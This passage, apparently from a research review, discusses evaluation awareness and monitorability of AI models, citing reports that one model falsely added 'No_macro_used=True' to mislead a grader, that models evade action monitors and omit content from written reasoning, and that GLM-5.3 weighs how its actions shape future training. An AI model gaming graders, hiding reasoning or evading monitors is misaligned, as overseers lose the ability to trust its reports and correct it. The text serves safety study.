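In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and wrote nothing about being tested, but one of the NLA's texts read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the explanation for any of those tokens referred to a test. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never said that it suspected a test.

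The threshold of 5% comes from real coding sessions, where the method flagged 2 of 50, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. Counting any one of 50 explanations also magnifies errors. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of a false reference to a test, the method would flag

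1 − 0.99^50 = 0.39

or 39% of responses. The low rate in real sessions suggests that such errors are much rarer than that.

Stronger evidence comes from changing how much the situation looks like a test. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven. Pushing the activations toward or away from test awareness also moved the measure in the expected direction. However, the measure does not estimate the absolute level of awareness well. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand often misses the relevant passage.

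None of this shows that Opus 4.6 was hiding its suspicion. Not mentioning a belief is different from denying it, and the model might have answered truthfully if asked. A training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview is closer to concealment. The instructions ruled out macros, but the model used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA's texts described this line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output never did. The transcript itself shows that the model made a false statement, so only the claim about its motive depends on the NLA.

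Newer models seem to act more often on the belief that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review audit transcripts. In 43% of them, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behavior. If the model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, a true confession could look false to an auditor who checks it against the model's behavior.

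### Ability to conceal and concealment in use

A model that can hide something may never do so. One of Anthropic's system cards reflects this distinction by including, among its capability tests, whether the model can hide a secret password and whether it can take an action only very rarely.

Most of the recent evidence about released models concerns what they are able to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes tests that the institute ran before models were released. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

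The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In simulated tests, some recent models evaded a monitor of their actions more often than earlier ones had. The institute gives no figures for how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

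This ability may grow without anyone intending it. Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as their basic ability to predict text improves. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. Written reasoning would then become less reliable for an auditor, who would depend more on activations and direct questions.

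GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, is a different case because it writes its worrying reasoning down openly. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes this reasoning in transcripts from standard tests at Apollo Research, a safety organization. The model sometimes reasons, unprompted, that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely after further training, and takes this into account. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of attempts to work out what earns a reward. The model seems to treat the goals it is protecting as the ones its developers want. A model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well only until training ended.

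OpenAI has published similar examples from an internal model. In some, the model added warnings or disclosures to its work with future training in mind, and in others it wrote a request for its output to be excluded from training. Both show reasoning about the model's own training, but neither is concealment, since the model, if anything, disclosed more than it had to.

Self-reports can also be useful in everyday operation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for misuse immediately after it responds. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. However, Claude is mainly judging what users ask for, which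 it can read in the conversation and has no obvious reason to hide, so the result is little evidence of whether it would report a habit of its own.

It is unclear whether any developer has used an introspection adapter to audit a model before release. The audits of Claude described above relied on reading activations. An adapter would be least effective in such an audit, because the model's own habits would all have been in the base model before the adapter was trained.
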